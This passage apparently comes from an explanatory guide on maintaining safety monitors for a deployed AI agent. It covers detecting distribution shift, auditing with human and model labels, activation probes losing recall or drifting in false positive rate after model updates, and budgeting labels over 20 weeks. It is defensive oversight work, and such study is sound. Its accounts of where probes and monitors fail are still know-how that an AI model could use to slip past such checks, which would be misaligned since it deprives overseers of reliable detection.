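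Suppose the company's monitor passes ten transcripts in which the agent negotiates a contract. New probes that still classify the six known kinds correctly can flag eight of these transcripts, but only one of ten held-out code transcripts. The monitor's training has therefore given it little basis for judging negotiations. The monitor may still be right about all ten, so this result is a reason to buy labels but not yet to retrain.

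The test requires the developer to keep the original training data, which privacy rules may forbid. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoid this by fitting a range of plausible classifiers before launch. For each batch of familiar data, they record the largest disagreement between any of these classifiers and the deployed one. They raise an alarm when the largest disagreement on a new batch exceeds nearly all the recorded values. They prove that the method detects damaging shifts without flagging harmless ones, but only under assumptions about how the data changes.

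*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) corrects the objective used to train classifiers to disagree, which improved detection on a medical dataset with five classes. The old and new objectives are equivalent when there are only two classes, so the correction is irrelevant to most monitors.

None of these tests can detect a change in what counts as harmful. If customers begin to expect the agent to ask before every deletion, the transcripts may look the same while some correct labels change.

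### Random audits

The company can detect that sort of change only by labeling some real transcripts. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, show how to make a small number of labels go further. A language model labels a large sample, and people label a small random one to correct the model's bias:

estimated error = error on the large sample, judged by the model + (error on the small sample, judged by people − error on the small sample, judged by the model).

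Suppose the monitor is wrong on 3% of 2,000 transcripts, according to the language model's labels. On another 100 transcripts, the language model's labels show four monitor mistakes and human labels show six. The monitor's estimated error rate is then 3% + (6% − 4%), or 5%.

The method raises an alarm when the error since launch exceeds the pre-launch error by more than a chosen margin, after allowing for chance. The developer can cap the probability of ever raising a false alarm at, say, 5%, no matter how long the audit runs or how bad the language model's labels are. Methods that use no human labels can have such a guarantee only by assuming that the deployed model's confidence is accurate, which is hard to check.

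The method tracks the average error since launch, so it responds slowly to a sudden rise. If the error has been 2% for 20 weeks and jumps to 10%, the average after one bad week is only 2.4%. The company should also look at each month separately.

### When the watched model changes

An activation probe can fail even if the traffic stays the same, because an update to the monitored model changes the activations the probe reads. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained four kinds of probe on two small language models, froze the probes, and tested them after twelve kinds of model update.

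Storing the model's numbers at lower precision, called quantization, did little damage. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning the model caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. The damage also varied with what the probe detects:

| What the probe detects | Cases in which AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
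|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −12 points |
| Unsafe requests among safe look-alikes | 8% | −0.005 | −3 points |

Probes for high-stakes situations lost very little AUROC, but they lost the most recall at a strict threshold. A company that checked only AUROC would have thought most of these probes were fine.

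Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a related problem with the threshold. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the watched model with a later public version. In 11 of 18 tests, the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.006. In another test, the probe flagged fewer prompts and its recall fell from 74% to 37%, with almost no change in AUROC. Most of the large changes came from turning a base model into a chat model, which a company with a working agent is unlikely to do. However, those tests also differed from the others in other ways.

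*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety classifiers collapsed completely after small simulated changes to the embeddings they take as input. Real updates seem to do less damage.

### What repairs cost in labels

Most repairs need no new labels. Duan ran the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. The standard was loose, because a repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, but the typical recovery was nearly complete. Retraining the probe on the new activations also recovered a median of 98% of the loss, and a developer who has kept the original labeled examples can do that without buying more.

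Realignment doesn't necessarily fix the threshold. When Shire and Kim tried it, AUROC stayed high, but with one of their two kinds of map the false positive rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test. They got better results by scoring 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and resetting the threshold to flag 1% of them. This brought the false positive rate within 2% of its target on average.

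The stored prompts must be known to be harmless. Shire and Kim also tried a version that uses unlabeled live traffic. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% between the two measurements, the method treated the extra harmful prompts as a change in the model and raised the threshold. Recall fell to between 21% and 32% as a result.

A developer with many probes can check the most fragile ones first. Duan trained a predictor on facts known before the update, such as the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. When there was time to recheck only 30% of the probes, ranking them this way found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler rankings. A company with one probe can more easily count how many stored harmless prompts now score above the old threshold. In Shire and Kim's first set of tests, this count detected 94% of cases where the false positive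 rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC detected 2%.

A different probe design may also prevent some of the AUROC loss after an update. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that read how an activation compares with those of fixed reference examples. Shire and Kim report that these probes lose less AUROC after an update than probes that read the activation itself.

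### The case against waiting

Money held back can't prevent the first failure, which may be the most expensive. Suppose that spending the $10,000 before launch would raise recall from 75% to 80%, that customers' agents take 20 harmful actions a month, and that each missed one costs $2,000 on average. Waiting then costs an extra $2,000 a month, which adds up to the full $10,000 after five months. If the monitor missed a single large harmful payment in the first week, the loss could be far greater.

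The company may also be unable to read the transcripts it most needs. Customers may refuse to let outside labelers see their email or payments, and those who agree may use the agent differently from those who don't, so a random sample of their transcripts may not represent all traffic. A language model could label transcripts on the customer's own systems and report only totals. This would protect privacy, but the labels would be weak and nobody could check them individually.

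A random sample of real traffic may contain no examples of rare harms. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful and the whole $10,000 is spent on having generalists label 1,000 random transcripts, there is a 37% chance that none of them will be harmful. At one in 10,000, the chance is 90%. Most of the dangerous examples will still have to come from staging or from transcripts the monitor flags.

These objections justify spending most of the budget before launch, and the company's plan to hold back a sixth of it seems reasonable. It could hold back more if it launched to a few customers first, or if a person approved the agent's riskiest actions during the first months, because the monitor's early misses would then do less harm.

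### Spending the $10,000

The company can spread the money over 20 weeks:

| Use | Labels per week | Cost per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transcripts | 15 generalist | $150 | $3,000 |
| High-scoring transcripts that set off no alarm | 10 generalist, 1 expert | $200 | $4,000 |
| New kinds | None until needed | $150 | $3,000 |

The reserved budget doesn't need to pay for labels on alarms, because somebody has to check those anyway and the company can keep the verdicts. It can go to transcripts that score just below the threshold, which nobody otherwise checks. If the monitor ranks cases at all well, its misses will be easiest to find there. The weekly expert label can go to an infrastructure or payments transcript, the two kinds that generalists judge badly.

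For each random transcript, the generalist records the kind of work and a verdict. For infrastructure and payments transcripts, the generalist needs to record only the kind. A new kind that makes up 5% of traffic has about a 95% chance of appearing in the random sample within four weeks, while one that makes up 1% has about a 45% chance. The company can also run the disagreement test on each week's unlabeled transcripts. If the test raises an alarm, that week's labels for high-scoring transcripts should go instead to the transcripts the new probes disagreed about.

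The company should draw on the reserve when two transcripts of the same unlisted kind appear within four weeks. A kind that makes up 5% of traffic would trigger this rule about 80% of the time, and one that makes up 0.5% only about 4% of the time. The company then buys ten expert labels on that kind for $1,000. If the monitor is wrong on two or more, the company spends the other $2,000 on 20 more labels, some of them on staged harmful transcripts, and has a person approve the agent's riskier actions in that kind of work until the monitor has been retrained. The total of 30 labels is close to the 32 that made a clear difference for McKenzie and colleagues.

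The high-scoring group, which produces 44 labels every four weeks, also needs a trigger. If five or more of those transcripts are harmful, the monitor is missing too much. The company should then lower the threshold if its reviewers can handle the extra alarms. It should also then move $100 a week from random transcripts to high-scoring ones for the next four weeks, which still leaves five random labels a week. If eight weeks pass without a harmful transcript in this group, half of its money can go to the reserve.

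When the company retrains the monitor, it should train on labels from earlier months and test on the latest month's random ones.

When the agent's model is updated, the company should use computing time before it buys new labels. It already has 20,000 staff transcripts, of which experts found 16 to be harmful. It removes those 16, scores the rest with the updated model, and resets the threshold to flag 0.25% of them, the same false positive rate as before. Then it rescores its 108 dangerous test transcripts. If recall has fallen by more than ten points, it retrains the probe on its existing labels using the new activations. It should draw on the reserve only if retraining fails, since the updated agent may also have started to make mistakes that none of the stored transcripts contain.
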